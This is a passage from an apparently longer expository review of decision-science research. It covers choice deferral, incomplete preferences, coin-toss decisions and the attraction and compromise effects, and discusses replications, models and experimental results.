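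Luce (1998), in *Choosing to avoid*, looked at trade-offs that are unpleasant to think about, such as giving up some safety in a car for other benefits. In Luce's experiments, people were more likely to avoid a choice when the trade-offs were emotionally difficult. Luce's explanation is that keeping the status quo spares the buyer from facing the trade-off.

### Forty replications

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, went back to this work. They re-examined the published data and ran 40 new studies with a total of 26,703 participants. Some repeated the original experiments directly, and others tested the same idea with different materials. Between them, the studies covered the three main ways in which psychologists had manipulated conflict:

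- offering two options that involve a trade-off instead of a single option, as Tversky and Shafir and Dhar had done;
- offering two options that involve a trade-off instead of two where one dominates the other, as Tversky and Shafir had done;
- making the trade-off between the options harder or easier, as Luce had done.

The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings can be replicated. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson concluded that further research would be needed to reveal a robust link between these manipulations and deferral. Simonson's involvement makes this conclusion somewhat more credible, because he had helped build the older literature and co-chaired Dhar's dissertation committee.

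The new studies averaged almost 670 participants each, whereas Dhar's first study had about 50 in each group. With groups of that size, chance alone will produce a gap of ten percentage points about a third of the time. Dhar's result looks stronger when the four products are combined (p < 0.01), but that test appears to count each student's four answers as coming from four different people.

Some people may defer because of conflict even if the average effect fails to replicate. An attractive second option may make some shoppers hesitate but give others something they would rather buy, so the two effects could cancel out. This explanation doesn't apply to Luce's comparison, though, where the number of options stays the same and only the difficulty of the trade-off changes. Accepting it also means giving up the original claim that conflict is strong enough to raise deferral overall.

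In a related paper from 2003, Dhar and Simonson proposed that when people are allowed to choose nothing, compromise options, which are moderately good in every respect, lose the most support. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications, which support only some of the original hypotheses. Across these studies, being able to choose nothing did not systematically draw people away from any particular kind of option.

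### Paying not to choose

Most of the early experiments involved imaginary purchases. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* used real headsets and charged people for deferring. The experimenters chose five models with similar prices but different strengths. For example, the only wireless headset came from a little-known brand. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. Some had to choose a headset from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now".

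At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset she chose. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who had chosen a headset and then changed their minds lost £4 or £6.

Thirty-five per cent of subjects chose to defer, and they did so at almost half of the menus. The rate of deferral was about the same in the first experiment, where subjects could try on the headsets before making their final choice, as in the second, where they learned nothing new, so they do not seem to have deferred mainly to get information.

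Deferring a choice once cost a subject less than a penny on average, because she paid the charge only if she won and the computer had drawn the menu she deferred on. Deferring also protected her from the much larger penalty for changing her mind. The results show that some people will pay a tiny amount to avoid committing themselves, but not that they valued deferring highly.

They also don't show that people deferred because of conflict. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred at least once when the menu held a single headset. They had no alternatives to choose between, and they would have to take that headset in the end. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant, and report that including them would not change the main results. But they were more than a third of the people who could defer in that experiment, so a good deal of deferral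 evidently has causes other than conflict.

The experiment mainly tested whether people choose more consistently when they can defer. People contradicted themselves if, for example, they took headset v when w was available and later took w when v was available. Of those who had to choose every time, 57 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer. The difference was statistically significant only when the data from the two experiments were combined (p = 0.018).

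Part of the gap is automatic, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus, and subtracted the share who passed the test by luck. The corrected scores were 57 and 61 per cent, a gap of only four points. A separate experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference in consistency.

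A personality questionnaire gives better evidence that forcing a choice makes indecisive people less consistent. Subjects rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I delay deciding". Among the most indecisive third, 47 per cent chose consistently when they had to choose, compared with 78 per cent when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 per cent and 72 per cent. Indecisive people seem to contradict themselves mainly when they have to make choices they would rather put off.

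### Waiting for a clear winner

Costa-Gomes and colleagues explain the deferrals with the dominant-choice model, the one in which Gerasimou's gift-card subjects put off a choice unless some option was at least as good as all the rest. In symbols, a person's acceptable choices from a menu M are

C(M) = {x in M : x ≽ y for every y in M}.

If no option passes this test, C(M) is empty and she defers. "Dominant" here means best according to her own preferences, so an option can be dominant without being better in every respect.

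The flats from the earlier example illustrate the rule. The woman cannot rank A or the slightly discounted A+ against B, but the much cheaper version of A is better than all three.

| Flats on offer | Flat at least as good as all the others | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Takes A |
| A and B | None | Defers |
| A and A+ | A+ | Takes A+ |
| A, A+ and B | None | Defers |
| A, A+, B and the much cheaper A | The much cheaper A | Takes the much cheaper A |

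Adding an option can therefore lead someone to put off a choice, as it did for Schelling, and adding a good enough one can lead them to choose after all. When she does take a flat, her choices never contradict each other. If she takes one flat when a second is available, she likes the first at least as much as the second. She could take the second when the first is also available only if she were indifferent between them.

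One subject in the headset experiments behaved this way. She took headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and z from a menu of z, w and y, but she deferred when v and z were the only options. The model explains her choices if she prefers both v and z to w and y but cannot rank v against z. It then implies that she will also defer when all four are on the menu, and she did.

For 81 per cent of the subjects who deferred at least once, the dominant-choice model fitted better than the model with complete preferences, and for 30 per cent it fitted perfectly. The 81 per cent is not very impressive, because the rival model assumes that people never defer and so counts every deferral as a mistake. Someone who deferred out of boredom could easily be classed as having incomplete preferences. Eight people deferred at all or nearly all of the menus, and the dominant-choice model can fit them by assuming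 that they could rank almost nothing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that the fit shows only that their subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and does not prove that they did.

The model also can't explain why adding an inferior second product made Dhar's students more willing to buy, if that effect is real. In the model, people already choose the first product when it is offered alone, so adding a worse one can't make them more likely to buy.

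A later experiment tested more directly whether people defer when there is no clear winner. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 subjects in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each. Some menus contained a lottery that was plainly better than the rest. Others involved a trade-off. For example, two lotteries each had a 25 per cent chance of paying nothing and an average payout of €12, but one otherwise paid €10 or €20 and the other €9 or €24. Subjects who deferred could be charged 50 cents and received no new information.

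Subjects rarely deferred, and when they did, they mostly faced menus without a clear winner or with complicated lotteries. This fits the dominant-choice model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people defer to avoid mental effort. One of the hardest menus offered the same trade-off as in the example but with all the chances of winning halved, so subjects had to work with probabilities such as 17.5 per cent. A person might well put off that choice even if she would have a firm preference once she had worked it out.

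### Too many options, or too many close ones?

A related claim, known as "choice overload", is that people are more likely to walk away when there are more options. Interest in it grew after 2000, when Iyengar and Lepper reported that shoppers who stopped at a display of 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who stopped at a display of six. Ten years later, Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Chernev and colleagues found in a 2015 meta-analysis that overload depends on factors such as how hard the options are to compare and how unsure people are of what they want. In the headset experiments, people put off choosing about as often with two headsets as with five.

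Overload matters here only if a larger menu causes trouble by adding close rivals. Chernev and colleagues noted that people are more likely to buy from a selection that contains a dominant option. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, builds this into a model. Each option has a strength u, and the probability of choosing option a from a menu is

P(a) = (u(a) / sum of all the strengths on the menu)ᵖ, where p is greater than 1.

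The choice probabilities add up to less than one when there are at least two options, and the remainder is the probability of deferring. If p = 2, we can imagine that the person evaluates the menu twice and takes an option only if it ranks first both times. With two equally strong options, each has a probability of (½)² = ¼, so she defers half the time. If one option is nine times as strong as the other, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, and she defers 18 per cent of the time.

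Adding options to a menu can make deferral more or less likely. In Gerasimou's example, a person choosing between two options of strengths 10 and 0.1 defers about 2 per cent of the time. Adding a close rival of strength 9.9 raises this to just over 50 per cent, and then adding a fourth option of strength 100 lowers it to 29 per cent.

This could explain why studies of overload disagree, but it assumes that people defer more when options are close, and the 40 replications have made that less certain. The model also implies that people always take an option when it is the only one, but about 40 per cent of Dhar's students declined a single attractive product. The model therefore leaves out a large share of ordinary deferral.

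### Running out of time

*The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) explains deferral by adding a time limit to a common type of psychological model. In this type of model, evidence for each option builds up as a person thinks, with some random variation, and the person takes the first option whose evidence reaches a threshold. If no option has reached the threshold when the time limit expires, the person defers.

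The evidence for flat A builds up while the woman thinks about rent, and the evidence for flat B builds up when she turns to location, so she may run out of time before either reaches the threshold. If A were better on both counts, she would decide quickly, because both would add to the evidence for it. She would also put off choosing between two poor flats, because the evidence for either would build up slowly.

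Bhatia and Mullett showed that a model of this type can reproduce eight published findings about deferral. They then ran an experiment in which the same people made choices both with and without the option to defer. As the model predicted, how long decisions took was robustly related to how likely people were to defer them. This result supports the model better than the eight findings do, because two of those findings, Tversky and Shafir's dominance effect and Dhar and Simonson's claim about compromise options, are now in doubt.

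A time limit can make people put off a choice even when they can rank all the options. Someone who slightly prefers flat A but has only an imprecise sense of that preference may run out of time as often as someone who cannot rank the flats. More thought would probably help the first person, but the second could think for a month and still have no preference.

### Other reasons to wait

People also put off choices simply because the choices are important. In seven experiments, *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* found that people deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on whether the options conflicted, and it disappeared only when one option was clearly dominant. People seem to treat importance itself as a sign to take their time, which may be a sensible habit in general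 even where it gains them nothing.

The usual examples of hard choices, such as careers, medical treatments and homes, all involve conflicting values, but they are also important, and people often lack information about them. Any of these could explain why someone takes months to choose between two careers. To isolate the effect of conflict, an experimenter has to hold importance and information constant. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson called into question most of the studies that tried to do this by changing which options were offered.

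A more promising method is to find out which options each person cannot rank, instead of assuming that a given pair will cause conflict in everyone. *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2022) found that the same person may welcome having a choice in one case and avoid it in another, depending on her preferences over the options. The results for indecisive subjects in the headset experiments are consistent with this. Conflict may well lead some people to defer some choices, but nobody has yet shown that it is a general cause of deferral.

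## When do people pick at random or toss a coin?

People cannot always put off a choice. If the letting agent needs an answer by Friday, the woman deciding between two flats has to choose one, even if she has found no reason to prefer it. She can take whichever flat comes to mind first or toss a coin.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person chooses when she takes an option because she prefers it, and picks when she is indifferent between the options but takes one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets. Someone who may take only one would rather have a sweet than not, but has no reason to take any particular one.

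Strictly, this definition leaves out the woman with the two flats, because she is not indifferent. Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking* includes her case by defining picking as what a person does when reasons fail to single out one option and something other than a reason settles the choice. Stone treats a coin toss as a separate procedure. In practice, a person who picks on a whim may follow a bias she is unaware of, such as favouring whichever option comes first (AI models often show the same bias), while a fair coin favours neither option. But both procedures select one option without a reason to prefer it to the other.

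Ullmann-Margalit notes that picking need not be trivial, but she puts life-changing decisions in a separate category, "opting". A gifted young person who must become either a concert pianist or a mathematician is opting. They know when they decide that the choice will change what they believe and value, and that they can't reverse it. They may also keep comparing their life with the career they turned down. If this is right, people may be willing to toss a coin over dessert but not over a career, even when they find the two choices equally hard.

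### Would people accept a coin toss?

In 1994, the philosopher Peter Schaber claimed that people would readily toss a coin between two exactly equal options but would think it inappropriate if the options were only roughly equal. Reuter and Messerli tested this on 146 people, who first took the small-improvement test for two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank. They classed a choice as a hard case if a 5 per cent discount on one option did not sway the person, and treated the original options as equal if it did. Everyone then said whether it would be appropriate to toss a coin between the original two.

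| Choice | Accepted a coin toss between equal options | Accepted a coin toss in a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
| Two events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Two courses of study | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |
| All three | 53 of 82 (65%) | 37 of 64 (58%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and asking about the coin before the discount gave similar results. Most people in hard cases accepted the toss, so Schaber's claim looks wrong as a description of what people think. But the sample was small, so the true rate of acceptance could still be 20 percentage points lower in hard cases than between equals.

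The test also sorted people only roughly. Someone swayed by the 5 per cent discount may still have had a gap in her preferences, but one smaller than the discount. And someone truly indifferent between two drinks may ignore a discount of a few pence. Both mistakes would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The stakes made a clearer difference. In a second study, Reuter and Messerli put the coin question to the people from their earlier experiment on living abroad. When the stay was for one year, 62 of 83 people (74.7 per cent) accepted a coin toss. When it was for 25 years, only half did (39 of 78, p = 0.001). These figures include everyone, whether or not a small improvement would have swayed them, so they show the effect of importance, not hardness. Comments in the first study fit this. One person who faced a hard case wrote, "Can't leave a major decision to random chance",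 and people who did not face one gave much the same reason.

Chang holds that a person may select arbitrarily between two equal options, but should not settle a hard choice by tossing a coin, because she should put her will behind one of the options. This is a claim about what people should do, so a survey cannot refute it. Reuter and Messerli reply that the need to identify with a decision seems to depend on how important it is. Few people feel they must stand behind their choice of tea over coffee, however hard they found it to rank the two. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule against coin tosses, but it doesn't affect Chang's view of careers. By contrast, the philosopher Martin Peterson recommends deciding hard cases at random, partly to avoid being exploited through a series of trades.

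Part of Chang's argument is about which option is better, rather than how to choose between them. In a passage that Reuter and Messerli quote, she denies that a coin can settle whether a philosophical career is better than a legal one. She is surely right, but someone who agrees can still use a coin to decide which career to pursue.

### Randomising for real money

Economists have tested whether people randomise when their choices affect what they earn. The best-known experiment, by Agranov and Ortoleva in 2017, gave subjects the same choice between lotteries several times. In one part, the repeats came one after another, and the subjects knew this. A person with a firm preference should give the same answer each time, but 71 per cent of subjects switched between lotteries in this part, Adeney reports, and 90 per cent did so when other questions came in between. The 71 per cent is stronger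 evidence of randomising, because these subjects could hardly have forgotten their last answer or learned anything new. A later study of consecutive repeats found that 52 per cent of people always mixed their answers and 17 per cent never did, which suggests that randomising depends partly on temperament.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that people sometimes preferred to let a random device, such as a coin, decide for them. They argue that some people do this to avoid responsibility for the outcome. They also found a pattern in German university applications that fits this explanation, although applicants can have tactical reasons for how they rank universities.

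Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, went further and charged people for randomising. Their 100 subjects played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. An unfair offer gives the receiver conflicting motives, because accepting it brings her money and rejecting it punishes the unfairness. The experiment had three steps:

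1. The receiver said whether she would accept or reject each possible offer.
2. She could then give each offer a chance of acceptance instead, in steps of 10 per cent.
3. For one offer, which the computer drew, she said whether she would pay various fees of up to €2 to use this random answer in place of her plain yes or no.

Over 90 per cent of subjects randomised, and those who did randomised for about half of the offers on average. They took longer over randomised answers than over definite ones. They were willing to pay to randomise, and to pay more when the chances were close to even. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, so Qiu and Ong conclude that their subjects were indecisive.

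But a receiver may also pay for a random answer because it lets her adjust the punishment. Rejecting a stingy offer with 40 per cent probability costs the proposer less, on average, than rejecting it outright, so a receiver who knows exactly how harsh she wants to be might pay to randomize.

Another result is a reason to interpret all of these experiments cautiously. In a 2024 study that Adeney describes, Rehbeck and Stelnicki let people mix a larger and a smaller sum of money. More than 70 per cent of the mixtures gave some chance of receiving the smaller sum. Nobody has trouble ranking two sums of money, so people evidently sometimes mix out of confusion, curiosity or a feeling that the experimenter expects it.

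### Why do they do it?

Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by picking at random, and someone who can't rank them may do so because she has no better way to decide. A person who prefers one may still give varying answers because she has only an imprecise sense of her preference. The remaining explanation is hedging, in which a person prefers a random mix of the options to either one alone.

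The woman could use a coin toss to hedge between the two flats. She accepts weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on cheapness. Flat A scores 6.2, 6.5 and 6.8 at these weights, and flat B scores 6.8, 6.5 and 6.2. If she is cautious and judges each option by its lowest score, both flats are worth 6.2. A coin toss between them averages 6.5 at every weight, so by the same rule it is worth 6.5. She would therefore prefer the toss to either flat, and might pay a little for it.

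Researchers disagree about what to call this. Qiu and Ong treat this kind of cautious rule as a way of coping with incomplete preferences, so they take willingness to pay as evidence of gaps in preferences. Adeney classifies the same family of models as hedging. In their urn experiment, Cettolin and Riedl took willingness to pay as a sign of hedging and unwillingness as a sign of a gap. Some of the disagreement about how often gaps lead people to randomise therefore comes from differences in labelling.

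Adeney's experiment distinguishes between the explanations by having people return to their own mixtures. A subject first uses a slider to divide her weight between two lotteries. She then divides her weight between one of those lotteries and the mixture she made. If she made the mixture because she liked it best, she should now put all her weight on it. Suppose instead that she leans towards one lottery but her answers are noisy. If she gave a lottery 70 per cent of the weight the first time, she probably prefers it to the other lottery, and so also to a mixture of the two. She should again give it more than half. A subject who could not rank the lotteries could skip the question and receive a mixture that the computer chose. She should then skip the follow-up too.

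In the main version, about half of the answers put all the weight on one lottery. Of the answers that split the weight, 76 per cent fitted noise and 15 per cent fitted hedging, less than the 18 per cent that random answers would produce. Subjects skipped only 9 per cent of the questions in the first part. When they skipped a question, they answered its follow-up 76 per cent of the time, which we would not expect from a lasting gap.

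The case for noise is weaker than the 76 per cent suggests. Adeney's rule counts a subject as fitting the noise explanation if she splits her weight evenly in the first part, whatever she does next. These even splits make up about 40 per cent of the answers that Adeney credits to noise, but an even split is also a natural answer for someone who is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. Without the even splits, roughly 65 per cent of the mixtures fit noise, compared with 55 per cent for random answers. Subjects who skipped gave up all control over the mixture, and Adeney accepts that the skipping option probably understates how often people were unsure of their preferences.

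The case against hedging also depends on whether people recognised their own mixtures. When Adeney told another group that their earlier choices would reappear, the share of mixtures that fitted hedging rose to 24 per cent, above chance. Halevy and colleagues, using bets on shapes, had attributed a much larger share of mixing to gaps than Adeney did.

### Indifference and learning

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), a later version of their paper on repeated menus of lotteries, Dohmen and Gerasimou examined whether indifference could explain why people change their answers. They pooled each subject's five answers to the same menu and treated anyone who had chosen both A and B at different times as indifferent between them. On this reading, 26 per cent of the 308 subjects had complete and stable preferences across all 75 decisions.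 More than half of this 26 per cent had switched at least once, and would have been classed as inconsistent in an analysis without indifference.

Indifference cannot explain everyone's behaviour. About half of the subjects broke transitivity even after the pooling, for example by switching between A and B and between B and C but always choosing C over A. Both gaps and noise would produce this pattern. With gaps, C could be a slightly improved version of A, as in the small-improvement test. Even the consistent subjects are hard to classify, because 65 of the 68 people whose choices met the main requirements of a standard model of noisy preferences also fitted stable preferences, with or without indifference.

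Many subjects seem to have worked out what they wanted as they went along. In the first round of 15 menus, 34 per cent made choices that fitted a strict ranking of the lotteries. By the fifth round, 57.5 per cent did, although they got no feedback. At the end, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked subjects about pairs of lotteries where their first and last choices had differed. Subjects said they preferred their last choice in 71 per cent of cases, and that they did not know in only 3.5 per cent. This is evidence against both indifference and lasting gaps in their preferences as the main cause of switching, but subjects could not answer that the two lotteries were equally good, and saying "I don't know" may have felt like failing a test.

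Deferral did not decline in the same way. Subjects deferred 98 times in the first round and 97 times in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou see this as possible support for what the economist Amartya Sen called "assertive" incompleteness, where a person cannot rank the options even after more thought. But about 40 per cent of all deferrals came from the menu with the most awkward probabilities, so subjects may sometimes have deferred only because they didn't want to do the arithmetic.

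These choices were all between lotteries, where a person can often discover a preference by thinking harder about the odds, but thinking harder may not reveal a preference between two careers.

### Letting a coin decide about jobs and relationships

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) studied coin tosses outside the laboratory. Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website in 2013 where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. In about a year, it recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job and 1,686 about whether to end a relationship. Others were about diets, tattoos and facial hair. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, and about 30 per cent of them named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

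If the coin had no influence, about half of the people would still have acted in line with the toss. In the 2016 version of the paper, 63 per cent of those who answered the two-month survey had done so, with 67 per cent for less important decisions, such as going on a diet, and 56 per cent for important ones. These rates are probably too high. According to the friends' reports, 86 per cent of those who followed the coin answered the survey, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not. The people who came to the site were also unusually willing to consider a coin toss.

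Levitt then asked whether making a change left people happier. A simple comparison of those who quit their jobs with those who stayed would mislead, because the two groups differ in many ways. But chance alone determined who got heads, which usually meant "make the change". Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of a change as

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

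For important decisions, the estimated gain in reported happiness at six months was about one standard deviation. At two months, the effect was not statistically significant. In the published version, people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were also more likely to say they had made the correct decision.

The formula makes the result sensitive to small biases. For important decisions, heads, which meant "change", raised the share who made a change by only about 12 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies any difference in average happiness by about eight. If unhappy people were slightly less likely to answer the survey after getting heads, and this raised that group's average by 0.1 on the ten-point scale, the estimated benefit of changing would be about 0.8 points too high. Completed surveys also fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six, when the main effect appeared.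 Levitt considers such biases at length and thinks they are unlikely to explain the effect on happiness.

If the result holds, many of these people were probably not facing incommensurable options. If neither option were better, there would be no obvious reason for those who made a change to be more satisfied on average. A more natural explanation is that leaving was better for many of them and caution had held them back. But happiness is only one value, and someone who is happier after leaving a job may still find it hard to weigh that happiness against the lost income.

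In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt offered the rule of thumb that people who cannot decide should choose the change. This goes well beyond the evidence. The participants were mostly young, educated men who followed *Freakonomics*, and the happiness estimates cover only choices between a change and the status quo, leaving out questions such as which of two colleges to attend. The rule doesn't help the woman choosing between two flats, since both would be a change.

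### Tossing a coin without obeying it

A coin toss may also help someone who does not intend to follow the result. A common suggestion is to toss the coin and notice whether the result pleases or disappoints you. The psychologists Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder studied this idea in *Catalyzing decisions* (2019) and found that using a coin strengthened people's feelings about the decision.

The toss may create stronger feelings rather than reveal a leaning that was already there. When the coin lands on flat A, the woman may start to picture herself living there, and so become attached to it or begin to miss flat B. If she was leaning towards one flat all along, the toss has saved her further deliberation. But if the toss created her disappointment at getting flat A, that disappointment is poor evidence that flat B is better, since she might have been just as disappointed to get flat B.

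## How does a worse third option sway the choice?

Adding a worse third option can settle a choice, even if nobody would take it. Suppose the letting agent shows the woman flat D, which scores 7.8 for cheapness and 4.8 for location. Flat A (8 and 5) is better on both counts, so she has no reason to take D. Flat B (5 and 8) has a better location than D but costs more. D is a decoy because A dominates it and B does not. In many experiments, people have been more likely to choose an option like A when an option like D is available. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect.

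A new option can also help an existing one without being worse than it. If the agent instead showed her a flat that was much cheaper than A but in a bad area, A would become the middle option. People tend to choose an option more often when it moves into the middle, which is called the compromise effect.

### The first experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and televisions. Each option had two attributes. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and was rated 50 for quality, while its rival cost $2.60 and was rated 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but was rated only 40.

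Students chose the decoys about 2 per cent of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was much weaker, and the favoured options' share fell only from 56 to 53 per cent. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

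In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found larger effects among 372 students. The table shows how often they chose a cheaper beer over a better one, and a more comfortable car over a more economical one.

| Product | No decoy | With a decoy it dominates | With a decoy its rival dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper beer | 31% | 43% | 19% |
| More comfortable car | 39% | 62% | 23% |

Simonson was also the first to demonstrate the compromise effect, using products such as pocket calculators. Models with more functions were more likely to need repair. A model with 16 functions got 48 per cent of choices when the others had 8 and 24, but 26 per cent when the others had 24 and 32. Across five products, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of 11 comparisons.

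### Which rules of consistency do people break?

The attraction effect breaks a condition called regularity: adding an option to a menu can't raise the probability that people choose one of the existing options. In symbols, if menu M is part of a larger menu N, then for every option x in M,

P(x, M) ≥ P(x, N).

Any group of people with fixed rankings and no ties meets this condition, for the same reason that a second bargain should not make more shoppers wait. Anyone who takes flat A when D is available would also take it without D. Most models of choice at the time assumed regularity, and earlier experiments had supported it.

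For a single person, the corresponding rule is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she would take A but not B when both are available, she should not be willing to take B from any other menu that includes A. Someone who would take either flat when offered just A and B, but only A once D is added, breaks this rule.

The compromise effect is less clearly inconsistent. Simonson's calculator menus each had three models, so no menu contained another, and fixed rankings could just about produce the results. By regularity, at least 48 per cent of students would have chosen the 16-function model if the 24-function model had been its only rival. With the 32-function model added, 26 per cent chose the 16-function model and 29 per cent chose the new one. If rankings were fixed, the new model must have taken at least 22 of its 29 points from the 16-function model rather than from the more similar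 24-function model. This is possible but odd, since new products usually take most of their customers from similar ones.

### Why would a decoy work?

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue in *Reason-based choice* that people who face a conflict look for reasons that will resolve it and justify their choice to themselves and others. The woman can't say why cheapness should count for more than location, but A is better than D on both counts whatever her tastes, and that gives her a reason to choose A. Ariely and Wallsten (1995) similarly propose in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space* that people look for dominance because it simplifies the decision.

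Simonson tested the role of justification by telling some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to defend those choices. He promised the others confidentiality. Adding an option's own decoy rather than its rival's raised the option's share by about 17 points more among students who might have to defend their choices than among those promised confidentiality. This is good evidence that reasons matter for the attraction effect. But the compromise effect was only 2.6 points larger among students who might have to defend their choices, so the need to justify a choice does not explain both effects equally well.

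Another possibility is that the decoy changes how the other options compare. The two beers differ by 20 points in quality, a gap that may look smaller once a third beer stretches the range of ratings from 20 points to 30. However, Huber and colleagues found that decoys raised the target's share by about 13 percentage points whether they stretched the range more or less, so a wider range can't be the whole explanation.

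People may also rank the options on each attribute rather than weigh the size of the differences. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes such a model. With only A and B on the menu, each flat comes first on one attribute and last on the other. When D is added, A comes first for cheapness and second for location, while B comes first for location and third for cheapness. Someone who gives credit for every place in the ranking will now favour A, even though she considers the same two attributes as before.

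In a third type of explanation, the decoy affects which options come to mind. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models a person who thinks of A whenever she notices D, because A clearly dominates D, but noticing D doesn't make her think of B. This could also explain why decoys sometimes work even when people can see but not choose them.

A decoy could also provide useful information. If D is typical of what is on the market, the woman learns from seeing it that A is a good deal. Simonson told students the range of values among all the brands on the market, which left them less to learn from the decoy, and the effect was still large.

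### Gaps can produce the effect on their own

These explanations all assume that the decoy changes how people see or weigh the options. In *Partially Dominant Choice* (2015), Gerasimou showed that the effect can arise even if a person's preferences stay the same, as long as they have gaps. If she can't rank any of the options on a menu M, she may take any of them. Otherwise, her acceptable choices are

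C(M) = {x in M : nothing in M is better than x, and x is better than something in M}.

The table shows how flat D compares with the other two at the three weights the woman considers reasonable.

| Weight on cheapness | Flat A (8, 5) | Flat B (5, 8) | Flat D (7.8, 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

A beats D at every weight. B beats D at 0.4 and 0.5 but loses to it at 0.6, so she can't rank B against D. When only A and B are available, she may take either. When D is available too, nothing beats A or B, but only A beats something, so she takes A. A mirror-image decoy that scored 4.8 for cheapness and 7.8 for location would lead her to take B instead. The letting agent could therefore steer her to either flat, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could exploit the effect through a series of trades.

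The second condition is essential because gaps make the effect possible but don't guarantee it. If she were willing to take any flat that no other flat beats, she could still take either A or B after seeing D.

The rule has no such effect on someone who is indifferent between A and B. If she likes them equally and prefers A to D, by transitivity she must also prefer B to D. Both flats beat something, so the decoy does not favour either. A decoy also can't sway someone who already prefers B to A, because A is then no longer unbeaten. Gerasimou notes that most experiments can't test this last prediction, because they show different menus to different people and so can't show whether anyone abandoned an option she had preferred.

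The rule also implies that a decoy can be too bad to work. A flat that scored 7 for cheapness and 4 for location would still be a decoy, since A is better on both counts and B is not. But its combined scores would be 5.2, 5.5 and 5.8, so B would also beat it at every weight, and she would again be free to take either A or B. But if people want a reason that doesn't depend on their tastes, this decoy should still favour A.

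The beer experiment is a rough test of the rule. Huber and colleagues' most extreme decoy was a $1.80 beer with a rating of 30. Many students must have preferred the $2.60 beer with a rating of 70 to this decoy, and the rule predicts that the decoy would not affect their choice. Yet the extreme decoys worked about as well as the moderate ones across the products where they used them. This is evidence against the rule as a full explanation, but it isn't decisive, because nobody asked the students whether they could rank the decoy against the rival.

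The rule also does not explain the compromise effect. When each of three calculators is better in one respect and worse in another, a person may be unable to rank any of them, and the rule then allows her to take any one, without favouring the middle option.

The rule may help to explain deferral, however. *Asymmetric dominance, deferral and status quo bias in a behavioral model* (2015) extends the idea to cases where people can decline to choose, and accounts for findings that decoys have a stronger effect in those cases. We might explain this by treating waiting as another option. Suppose a shopper can't rank buying a Sony CD player against waiting. If the shop also has an inferior player, the Sony beats it and waiting does not, so she buys the Sony. If the effect is real, this would explain why an inferior product made people more willing to buy in the early experiments on deferral.

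### Does it happen outside numerical tables?

Most early experiments described products with two numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. The decoys included a mouldy orange, diluted Kool-Aid and the film *Speed 2*. None of the studies found an attraction effect.

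In 14 of the 19, the share of the option that the decoy resembled fell, which Frederick and colleagues call a "repulsion effect". For example, the share choosing a spring water fell from 70 to 52 per cent when people could also choose one named "Duck Fart". A bad example may put people off the whole category. But most of the falls were small, and some happened partly because people chose the decoy, as up to 13 per cent did. Only the fall for spring water was significant at the 1 per cent level. The studies are much better evidence that the attraction effect is often absent than that it usually reverses.

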